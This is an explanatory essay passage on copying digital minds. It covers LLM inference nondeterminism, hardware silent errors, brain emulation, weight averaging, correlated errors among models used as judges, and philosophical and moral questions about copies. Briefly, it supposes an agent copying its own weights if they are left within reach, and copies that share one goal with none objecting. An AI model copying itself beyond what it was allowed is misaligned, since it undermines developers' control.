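Living cells also copy digital information, since DNA has an alphabet of four letters, though it doesn't record anything the organism has learnt. The enzyme that copies DNA inserts a wrong letter perhaps once in 100,000, and proofreading and repair reduce the final rate to between one in a billion and one in ten billion. A human cell has about 6.4 billion letters to copy, so each division leaves roughly one to six new mistakes. Since each letter carries two bits, the hard drive's limit on errors per bit is 50,000 to 500,000 times stricter. The cell also has no fingerprint of the whole genome to check against, so any mistake that escapes repair is copied from then on.

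### What the running state includes

A language model's running state is fairly simple. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines repeatable output by the text so far and the state of the sampler, the program that picks each token from the model's probabilities. With the same weights, machine and software, these should determine everything the model writes next.

The model also keeps the keys and values it has calculated for each token in its context window. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, these take up about 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, while the text itself would fit in half a megabyte. But the model can calculate them again from the text, so storing them mainly saves time.

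Copying an agent also requires saving its notes, its files and any programs it has started. If the engineer forgets one of these, the copy will be confused about it but otherwise exact. Some things outside the agent are not duplicated. If the model planning the kitchen has ordered a worktop, both copies will remember placing the order, but there is still only one order, and either copy might cancel it.

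A brain emulation has no clear division between weights and running state, because its connection strengths change as it learns. A complete copy would need the current strength of every connection, the activity of every simulated cell, the levels of any simulated chemicals and the state of the simulated body. If the program uses random numbers to imitate the noise in nerve cells, the copy would also need the state of the random-number generator. All of this is ordinary data, and engineers could pause the program between two steps and save everything at the same instant, which nobody can do with a living brain.

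### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, coined the term "mortal computation" for computation that nobody can copy exactly. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his explanation that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation is lost when the hardware fails.

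Analogue hardware is the clearest example. A digital chip multiplies by switching large numbers of transistors on and off. An analogue circuit can multiply by applying a voltage to a component, because the resulting current equals the voltage times the component's conductance. Where several currents meet in a wire, they add up by themselves. An analogue circuit can therefore use much less energy than a digital chip, but no two of its components are exactly alike.

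Suppose a circuit should multiply its input by 0.6. On one device, a flaw makes every result 20% too small. Training adjusts the setting to 0.75, which gives the right results because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. On another device, every result is 20% too large. If somebody copies the setting of 0.75 to that device, it multiplies by 0.9 instead of 0.6. The second device needs its own training. It could learn by imitating the first device's answers, but this would transfer the skill only approximately.

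The same is true of brains. No two people have the same nerve cells with the same connections, and individual cells respond differently to the same input. The connection strengths from one brain would therefore be useless as settings for another. This is why, in Kurzweil's example, nobody can download another person's knowledge of French.

Two processors of the same family can differ in size, speed and internal design and still run the same program, because both perform the same fixed list of operations, called the instruction set. Kleiner defines an "immortal" computation as one built entirely from such a list of reference operations.

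Whether engineers could turn a brain's mortal computation into a program depends on why it is mortal. Kleiner notes that Hinton's idea can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, so engineers could capture it in an emulation by measuring the device as well as its settings. In the example, the file would record both 0.75 and 0.8, or just their product, 0.6, which works on any computer. On the second reading, the computation depends on hardware properties that go beyond what ordinary programs do, and measuring them might not be enough. Kleiner does not choose between them. Neuroscientists already simulate single nerve cells quite well on digital computers, which favours the first reading but does not settle the question for a whole brain.

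### The scan and the later copies

Scanning a brain to make an emulation loses detail, but the resulting file can then be copied exactly.

If the scan measures the strength of a connection as 0.50 when it is really 0.53, every copy of the file, from the first to the thousandth, will contain 0.50. A checksum can prove that a copy matches the file, but not that the file matches the brain, because there is no checksum of the brain to compare it with. Repeating the scan may also be impossible, because the most detailed method destroys the original by cutting the preserved brain into extremely thin slices to photograph with an electron microscope.

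Even a good wiring diagram leaves a lot out. In 1986, researchers published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells. It showed which cells connect to which, but not how strongly they affect one another or, in many cases, whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Decades later, the missing information was still an obstacle to simulating the worm faithfully.

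The largest complete brain to reach this stage so far is a fruit fly's. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues then simulated most of it. Each simulated cell followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passed a threshold. The simulation correctly predicted many of the cells involved when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. This is impressive for such a crude model, but the simulated cells did not learn, and nobody could check whether the simulation had kept anything this particular fly had learned.

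A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, some 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images alone took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are included. An emulated person could be copied exactly because the emulation would be a file, but this evidence suggests that nobody yet knows how to make such a file.

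### Why identical weights give different answers

Language models already exist as files, so we can test how their copies behave. Users who ask the same model the same question twice usually get two different answers, mainly because of sampling, in which the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A program generates the random numbers, and two copies that start it in the same state will get the same numbers. Engineers can also turn sampling off by always taking the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero.

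One would expect this to make every answer identical, but it often does not. The remaining cause is rounding. A processor cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal, so it stores a number very close to it. Every addition may then require more rounding. In standard double precision:

- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

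The two results differ only because the additions were done in a different order, not because of a fault in the processor. The difference can be large. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup>, which gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

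Thinking Machines Lab showed that the unpredictable timing of the many processors on a graphics chip is not the usual reason the order varies, though many engineers had assumed it was. When its researchers repeated the same large multiplication a thousand times on such a chip, they got exactly the same result every time.

The order changes because a server handles a user's request in a batch with other people's, and the software divides up the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With one request, two processors share the sum and calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four, each processor already has enough to do, so one of them adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. The last digits of a user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

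Such a small difference changes which token a model chooses only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But once the model has chosen a different token, that token becomes part of its input, and the rest of the answer may also differ.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The weights were the same each time, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

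All thousand answers had the same first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so the answers differed only in wording at that point. The consequences can be more serious in longer reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of graphics chips, can change a model's chain of thought and its accuracy.

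The fix was to make the software add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All thousand answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write a thousand short answers with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Other engineers have since tried to reduce this overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the remedy into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34%. It can be much higher on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow its whole batch, cutting the work done per second by 56%.

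Zhao and colleagues keep the faster software and control the size of the batch instead. Their system processes each user's prompt separately. While the model generates its answers, the system fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries, which keeps the batch size and the order of addition fixed. For a batch of 32 requests, one step of generation took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the earlier remedy and 32.6 with this one. The guarantee holds only if the type of hardware, the software versions and the division of the model among chips stay the same.

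Fixing the batch problem may not be enough, because the software can vary its work in other ways, such as reading a long prompt in one piece or several, or reusing saved keys and values instead of recalculating them. Qin and colleagues tested how such variations affected the repeatable modes of SGLang and of vLLM, a similar program, using two settings for each. They compared every bit of the scores used to calculate the model's probabilities, which is stricter than comparing words. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups gave matching scores in every test. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test.

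Qin and colleagues then built their own system and gave computer-checked proofs that such variations cannot change its scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than SGLang's, and more slowly than either program in normal use. The proofs assume, among other things, that the software translating the program for the chip works correctly.

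Two copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently if the software running them differs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, in August and September 2025, some Claude models began putting Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A change on Anthropic's own servers caused the problem, and users who reached the models through other companies' platforms were not affected. The fault was in the software around the weights, so a checksum of the weights would not have revealed it.

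### Chips that miscalculate

A few chips make arithmetic errors. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files went missing from a database at Facebook, now Meta, because of a single faulty processor core. When a program used this core to calculate the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup>, which is 156, the core returned 0, although it gave the correct result for 1.1<sup>52</sup>. The software used the result as the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and left it out. The machine's logs did not record the error.

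Tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of processors with silent errors. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few such "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines at Google.

Checksums cannot catch errors in calculation. If a chip calculates a wrong number and the drive stores it correctly, every copy's checksum will match even though the number is wrong. Error-correcting memory typically corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but it cannot detect mistakes made during a calculation, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

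In an article on its AI hardware, Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent errors at about one device in a thousand. The older kind of fault, in which radiation flips a bit, affected about one device in a million. If a thousand copies of a digital mind each ran on a separate device, Meta's rate implies a 63% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) that at least one device would be faulty. The copy on that device would sometimes make errors even though its weights were perfect.

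Errors during training are worse, because they end up in the weights and therefore in every later copy. Google estimated that such an error affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, and Meta blamed silent errors for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained fifteen machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent errors. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time, with the same data and a fixed order of calculation. The two models' weights grew steadily further apart, but both models predicted text almost equally well throughout, so the usual measure of progress did not reveal a problem.

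The researchers also gave an existing model, Mistral 7B, further training on sets of questions. On one set of mathematics questions, the version trained on a faulty machine got 36.8% right and the version trained on a healthy machine got 37.2%, but they gave different answers to 42% of the questions. Changing the order of the training examples on a healthy machine changed even more answers, 57%. The faults mostly produced a different model of about the same ability. One exception was a reading test on which the healthy version scored 91% and the version from another faulty machine scored zero, because an error occurred near the end of training and left no time to recover.

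Whether a flipped bit does damage depends partly on which bit it is. Computers store a number such as 20 as a fraction multiplied by a power of two (1.25 × 2<sup>4</sup>). Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training small models. Flipping bits of the fraction did not noticeably change the results, but flipping certain bits of the power could make a number enormous and spoil the training. They repaired most of the harm by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious.

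*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in the queries and keys, which determine what a model attends to, caused only a small disturbance at first but did the most lasting damage. Errors in several other parts of the network caused larger disturbances that faded as training went on. The paper's system therefore calculates the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results, and it uses checks that need less computation elsewhere. The full protection added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

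Comparing two runs of the same calculation can reveal arithmetic errors, roughly as a checksum reveals errors in stored data. But this works only if correct runs always give the same bits. A fixed order of addition therefore makes faulty chips much easier to find, which is useful even to someone who doesn't mind small differences in output, such as whether Feynman's birthplace is given as Queens or New York City.

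### How soon copies diverge

Engineers can already copy a language model's weights and running state exactly. They can also make its behaviour repeatable if they accept slower software, keep to one type of hardware and watch for faulty chips. Two copies set up this way would keep writing the same words as long as they received the same input.

Usually, however, people make copies to give them different work, and the copies' running states diverge at the first word that differs. In most language models, the weights stay identical unless somebody trains the copies further, even if one spends a month on kitchens and the other on tax returns. If somebody deletes the conversations and notes, the two copies are the same again.

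Two copies of the emulated accountant would diverge permanently. If they woke up in different rooms, they would see different things from the first moment, and the connections in their simulated brains would start to change differently. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, after a sixteen-hour day each would retain about 115,000 bits that the other did not have. At 10,000 times normal speed, that day would take less than six seconds.

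Even in identical rooms, the two accountants might diverge unless the computers running them used the same random numbers and added numbers in the same order. Suppose that a small difference in brain activity doubles every tenth of a second, a rate chosen only for illustration. A rounding difference of one part in 10<sup>16</sup> would then become as large as the activity itself after 53 doublings, or a little over five seconds. As with the answers about Feynman, the two accountants might still behave identically until they faced a close decision.

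The two copies would still be very similar for a long time. After a week at normal speed, each would have about 800,000 bits of new memories, less than a thousandth of the billion or so bits that Landauer's method estimates for a lifetime. Neither would have the other's new memories unless engineers found a way to pool what the copies had learnt.

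## Whether many copies make a superhuman mind or only more minds

Suppose an engineer makes a thousand copies of the emulated accountant. Each copy knows what the original knew, and gets tired and forgets to carry digits just as often. If one copy takes a mental arithmetic test, the other 999 make no difference to its score. Likewise, if a machine duplicated Aaryan Shukla, the record-breaking mental calculator, neither of the two resulting people would calculate faster than he did before.

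### Whose ability copying is

A digital mind is copyable in the same sense that a radio is portable, because someone or something else can do the copying. That person or program needs permission to read the mind's files, somewhere to write them and a computer to run the copy. A language model working as an agent might be able to copy itself if its developers had left its weights within reach, but anyone else with the same access could do it just as well.

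The usual reply is that we should assess the whole group of copies. Sotala argues that the group matters mainly on grounds of cost. Sotala quotes an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over eighteen years, and the child may still have to learn a profession. Another copy of a digital mind costs only the use of the hardware, and it starts with every skill the original had. If a profession takes ten years to learn, a thousand people need 10,000 years of study in total, while a thousand copies need only the ten years the original spent.

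How many copies can run depends on the hardware and on the kind of mind. Sotala imagines a mind that runs on 350,000 personal computers, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. Together, the computers would perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, enough for 12,000 copies of a mind that needs 10<sup>13</sup>. But that total is only about an eighth of Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate for a brain emulation, so the same computers could not run even one emulated person at normal speed.

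In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom contrasts copies with children, who start out helpless and remember nothing of what their parents learnt. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence* he defines a "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general fields. No member has to be exceptional, and Bostrom expects such a system to do best on problems that can be split into parts for different members to solve and check separately.

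Many problems divide only partly. Sotala cites a standard formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of a job can run in parallel on *n* processors, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If nine tenths of a job can be shared out, a thousand copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one. Even a million copies would not reach ten times, because the remaining tenth has to be done in sequence. One emulation running at ten times normal speed would therefore finish before a million copies running at normal speed. A common reply is that people with more workers take on larger jobs, in which a greater part of the work can be shared. An accountancy firm with a thousand staff, for example, has them work on a thousand tax returns at once instead of trying to finish one in seconds.

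The fair comparison for a thousand copies is therefore a thousand people. Organisations already achieve things that no individual could. But Sotala notes that they become less efficient as they grow, and that small factions can divert them from their goals. Bostrom thinks a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such problems.

A common goal matters more for co-operation than being copies does. Two copies of the accountant would both want to live in the accountant's flat and be married to the accountant's spouse, so their identical desires would conflict. In a similar story from Kant, Francis I of France says he wants what his brother Charles wants, which is Milan. Engineers might build an artificial mind with no self-interest, but an emulation would have whatever self-interest the person had. Sotala allows that emulations might co-operate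 no better than people do now. Cheap copying could then harm them, since employers could keep adding copies until wages barely covered the cost of the hardware.

### Sharing changes to the weights

Copies of a neural network can also pool what they learn, and Hinton considers this a decisive advantage. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical agents that each look at a different set of data and then average the changes to their weights. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in three copies of a network. Each copy trains on different text, which would raise the weight by 0.03 in the first copy, lower it by 0.01 in the second and raise it by 0.04 in the third. The average change is 0.02, so all three copies set the weight to 0.52. They do the same for every other weight, and are then identical again.

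In a podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. He has often contrasted this with speech, in which a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, a number that agrees with the rough figure of one bit per character of English. On these numbers, one exchange between networks carries as much information as ten billion sentences.

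The ratio overstates how much information the copies share. A report of 10,000 characters gives a copy only about 10,000 bits to learn, even if training on it adjusts a trillion weights. The copies could also send each other the report itself, and because they are identical, each would make the same changes after training on it. The real advantage of sending the changes is that the other copies don't have to do that training themselves, so a thousand copies could learn from a thousand reports by studying one each.

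When every copy takes one small training step before averaging, the result is the same as if one machine had taken one step on all the data. Developers have trained large networks this way for years, dividing each batch of text among many chips. The calculation is the same whether one describes it as a thousand copies teaching one another or as one network learning on a thousand machines.

Hinton says that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The figure is about right for the amount of text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has processed some 11 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 84,000 years without a break. Reading sixteen hours a day for seventy years would cover less than a thousandth of that. But people learn far more from each word. A child speaks fluently after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words,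 so some of the advantage of pooling only offsets the models' much less efficient learning.

### What averaging loses

Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything that any of them learned in the previous hour. Averaging the copies' weights does not achieve this. If only one copy in a thousand has read about an obscure chemist, averaging divides the resulting changes by a thousand, and the group may retain almost nothing. Adding up the changes would preserve that copy's contribution, but anything that all the copies had learned would change the weights a thousand times too much. Written notes avoid this problem because a program can merge a thousand files without changing their contents, though the copies must then find the right note among a thousand times as many.

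Exchanging weights after every step also requires very fast connections. A trillion weights of 8 bits each take up a terabyte, which takes more than thirteen minutes to send over a link that carries ten billion bits a second. DiLoCo, a method for training one model on widely separated groups of chips, reduces this communication by letting each group take many steps on its own before the groups average their changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the method can match or improve on ordinary training for the same amount of computing.

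The same paper says that this saving makes the groups' changes combine less well. A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second, and the task is to learn to multiply by 4. One copy learns the weights 4 and 1, and another learns 1 and 4. Both are right, but averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25. Copies that learn separately for longer have more chance to find solutions that do not work when averaged.

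Douillard, Dubey and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research continued work on the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). But the method is for training models. Once a language model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so when one copy spends the morning planning a kitchen, the others learn from the conversation only if somebody gives them the notes or includes the text in later training.

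Brain emulations are worse placed, since the first ones would lack the common format that Bostrom thinks they would need to swap memories. Emulations of different people would have no matching connections to average, though copies of the same accountant would at least start with them. Averaging the copies' connections after a short separation might work, or it might do to their memories what it did to the two-weight network, but nobody can test this yet.

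Until engineers found another way, the accountants would have to learn from one another by talking. Hinton calls the comparable process between analogue computers "slow and painful". If each of a thousand accountants gave the others a ten-minute summary of the day, listening to all of them would take nearly a week nonstop.

### What a vote adds

Even copies that learn nothing from one another can compare answers. Suppose three minds each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote fails when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

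3 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If three minds are each wrong 20% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. With nine such minds, the error rate falls to about 2%. But if the minds always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, however many of them vote.

Two exact copies that run identically give the same answer, so asking the second adds no information. A vote among copies can help only if something makes their answers differ, such as random sampling or different wording of the question. Voting then removes occasional slips, but it can make frequent mistakes more common. If a mind gets a particular yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote over three independent attempts raises the error rate to 64.8%.

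Different models often make the same mistakes, even though their developers chose different designs and data, so using several of them may help less than people would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

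Random choice is a low standard, because people and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so good models may all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. Kim and colleagues' comparison of pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Better models may therefore be less useful for checking one another's answers.

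The researchers also simulated the effect on hiring. Each of twenty firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had chosen a quarter at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, in which case rejecting them was not an error. But applicants whom the models wrongly rank low have little chance of an interview at another firm.

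### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often use a panel of language models to mark other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much more accurate such a panel is than its individual members. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of a hundred people counted as correct.

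Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges the formula is:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Independent judges with these error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by voting, but the panel reached 72.0%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one.

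Kohli's corresponding figure for the human annotators is 5.79 effective votes, so people's errors were also correlated, but less than the models'. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the annotators' own majority decided what was correct. Some of the models' shared errors may come from reading words such as "contradict" more strictly or loosely than the annotators did, rather than from bad reasoning.

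*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that voting failed even more clearly on questions about one country's laws. The table shows its results alongside those from Kohli's original test and two further sets of sentences.

| Test | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
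| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the fifteen models gave the right answer. Voting could not reliably identify it, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### How often everybody is wrong

A method that selects one answer from a group of models fails when all their answers are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set an upper limit on the accuracy of such methods. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions, all 67 models tested were wrong, so even a perfect way of choosing among their answers would get at most 94.8% right. Because this estimate rests on only 17 failures, the true rate of shared failure on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

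Chen also shows that knowing how often pairs of models fail together is not enough to work out how often all of them do. In an invented example, two groups, each with members A, B and C, answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each member gets two of the four questions wrong, and any two members have exactly one wrong question in common. Yet a majority vote gets one question right in the first group and three in the second. Someone who always knew which member to trust would get all four right in the first group but only three in the second.

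The hard part is knowing which member to trust. On one mix of questions, the best single model scored 92.3%, and choosing perfectly among fifteen models for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained programs to make that choice, but this barely improved the score. A language model given the same job chose the best overall model every time. Combining models rarely beat using the best one on tasks where Chen could check the answers.

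Mixed groups still have an advantage over clones. When the members were of similar quality, a group of models with different errors did better than a group made by questioning one model repeatedly. If someone already has a hundred copies of a good mind, adding one equally good mind that thinks differently may improve the group's judgement more than adding another hundred copies.

Chen's limit applies only to choosing among finished answers. Copies can also divide the work. If one finds the first half of a proof and another finds the second, the group can solve a problem that no member could solve alone.

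### A million steps without a mistake

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took division of labour to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so the researchers' twenty-disc version took 1,048,575.

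A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes in a million-move puzzle. To avoid this, Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for a single move in each call, giving it the present position and the previous move. They repeated each call until one answer led by a set number of votes, and threw away replies whose length or format suggested faulty reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using a small, cheap OpenAI model.

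A few votes are enough to make errors very rare. Suppose each attempt is right 99.9% of the time, mistakes are independent, and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win. The wrong answer then wins with a probability of about (0.001 ÷ 0.999)<sup>3</sup>, or one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is about one in a thousand.

These conditions are favourable. The prompt included a rule for finding the next move, so the model had to follow a method rather than discover one, and a short program can solve the same puzzle exactly. Most work does not divide so neatly into steps with a definite right answer, and voting would not have corrected a mistake the model made every time. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that a group of unreliable attempts can be far more reliable than any one of them.

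The experiment also did not depend on having many minds at once, since one model could make all the attempts in turn, as long as it started each one afresh. A person cannot easily do this, because someone who has just miscalculated eight sevens as 54 is likely to remember the 54 when checking. Engineers could return an emulated accountant to a saved state before every attempt, changing only the random numbers.

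### When copies check one another's work

Voting is most useful when the voters do not influence one another, but copies must influence one another to pool what they learn. If one copy reaches a false conclusion and passes it on, the others may adopt it, and a later vote will count the same mistake many times.

When a developer deploys thousands of copies of one model, they all have the same weaknesses. Because the members of Bostrom's copy clan share a goal, they would not quarrel over it, but there might also be no member to object when the goal, or the way of pursuing it, went wrong.

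Copies are poor at checking one another for a related reason. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated those less accurate than itself. It counted an answer as correct when both models had made the same mistake. A proof checker such as Lean does not share a model's mistaken beliefs about mathematics, so it can check the mathematics of a thousand copies much better than another copy could.

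### One person or several

So far each copy has counted as a separate mind, but some philosophers would question that. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a hypothetical case of fission, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a different body. Parfit assumes that either half is enough to preserve the man's memories and character. Two people wake up, each remembering the man's life and believing himself to be the man.

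There seem to be four possible answers to what has happened to him, and each is awkward:

- He has died. But if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had survived with it, and it is odd that a second success should kill him.
- He is the person with the left half. Nothing about the left half gives it a better claim than the right.
- He is the person with the right half, which is just as arbitrary.
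- He is both. But then the two must be the same person as each other, although they may live in different countries and never meet.

Parfit concluded that the man is neither of the two people, and that this matters much less than we think. He believed we care about survival because we want somebody in the future to continue our memories, character and intentions. After fission, two people do this, and Parfit considered that about as good as ordinary survival.

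Other philosophers disagree. David Lewis held that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Some believe there is a further fact about which of the two is the man, even if no test could reveal it. Those who think a person is a particular living body would say that the emulation was never the accountant, so copying it again raises no new problem about where the accountant went.

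Fission, in which one mind splits into two copies, would be routine for digital minds. Moving a mind between servers means copying its files and deleting the originals, so if an engineer forgets to delete them, two copies remain. A footnote in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* leaves open whether an exact or nearly exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one.

Whether copies count as one mind or several would have practical consequences. Sotala suggests that the law might treat an emulation as the same person as the human it came from, which would let it keep the human's property. Two emulations of the same person would then have the same claim to that person's home and the same liability for the mortgage. Sotala also reports Carl Shulman's suggestion that an emulation might accept deletion as long as its other copies survived. Copies that held this view could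 make large sacrifices for one another, but an emulation that rejected Parfit's view that psychological continuity matters more than identity would regard the same deletion as death.

Some questions can be answered without deciding whether a copy is the same person. If the engineer copies the accountant during a toothache, most people would say there are now two toothaches to relieve, whether they belong to one person or two.

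### Claims in large numbers

In that paper, Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if digital minds mattered morally. They conclude that fast, exact reproduction alone could give these minds enormous collective moral claims. A population that started with one digital mind and doubled every month would pass eight billion in under three years, if there were enough hardware to run it. The human population took nearly half a century to double from four billion to eight billion.

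Each of those minds could be ordinary. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income that governments pay equally to everybody. If a fund of $1 million a month supports a thousand people, each gets $1,000. If 999,000 digital minds join, everyone gets $1, which might be enough to run a digital mind but would not keep a human alive. If everyone had an equal vote, the digital minds would also control the fund, because they would be the majority.

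Fast copying could make digital lives short as well as numerous, because whoever owns the hardware could delete a mind and immediately replace it with a newer version. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this might produce a huge number of minds that die young, though they could have lived for a long time. If dying young is a serious loss, these minds would have an especially strong claim to the resources they needed to keep living.

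Shulman and Bostrom divide minds with superhuman claims into two kinds. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They suppose that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would provide 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than the same interests would in a human. If a super-patient and a person had equally painful toothaches and only one dose of painkiller was available, the super-patient would have the stronger claim to it.

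A large group of copies resembles a super-beneficiary as a whole, even though no member is a super-patient. The argument depends on the premise that the copies matter morally, which people who think consciousness requires a living brain would deny. It also depends on how we weigh the claims of existing minds against those of possible ones. Someone who believes we have duties to people who exist, but no duty to create more, could accept the argument for copies that are already running and still see no reason to start new ones.

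Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They do not recommend the second. The third is almost as good for maximizing total well-being, and it might be nearly as good for humans as the first, because digital minds could make total resources so much larger. They also consider limits on copying, because we would accept such limits for ourselves. If people could duplicate themselves at will, nobody would want elections to go to the candidate who could afford the most duplicates, and the law might require whoever made duplicates to share a single vote with them.

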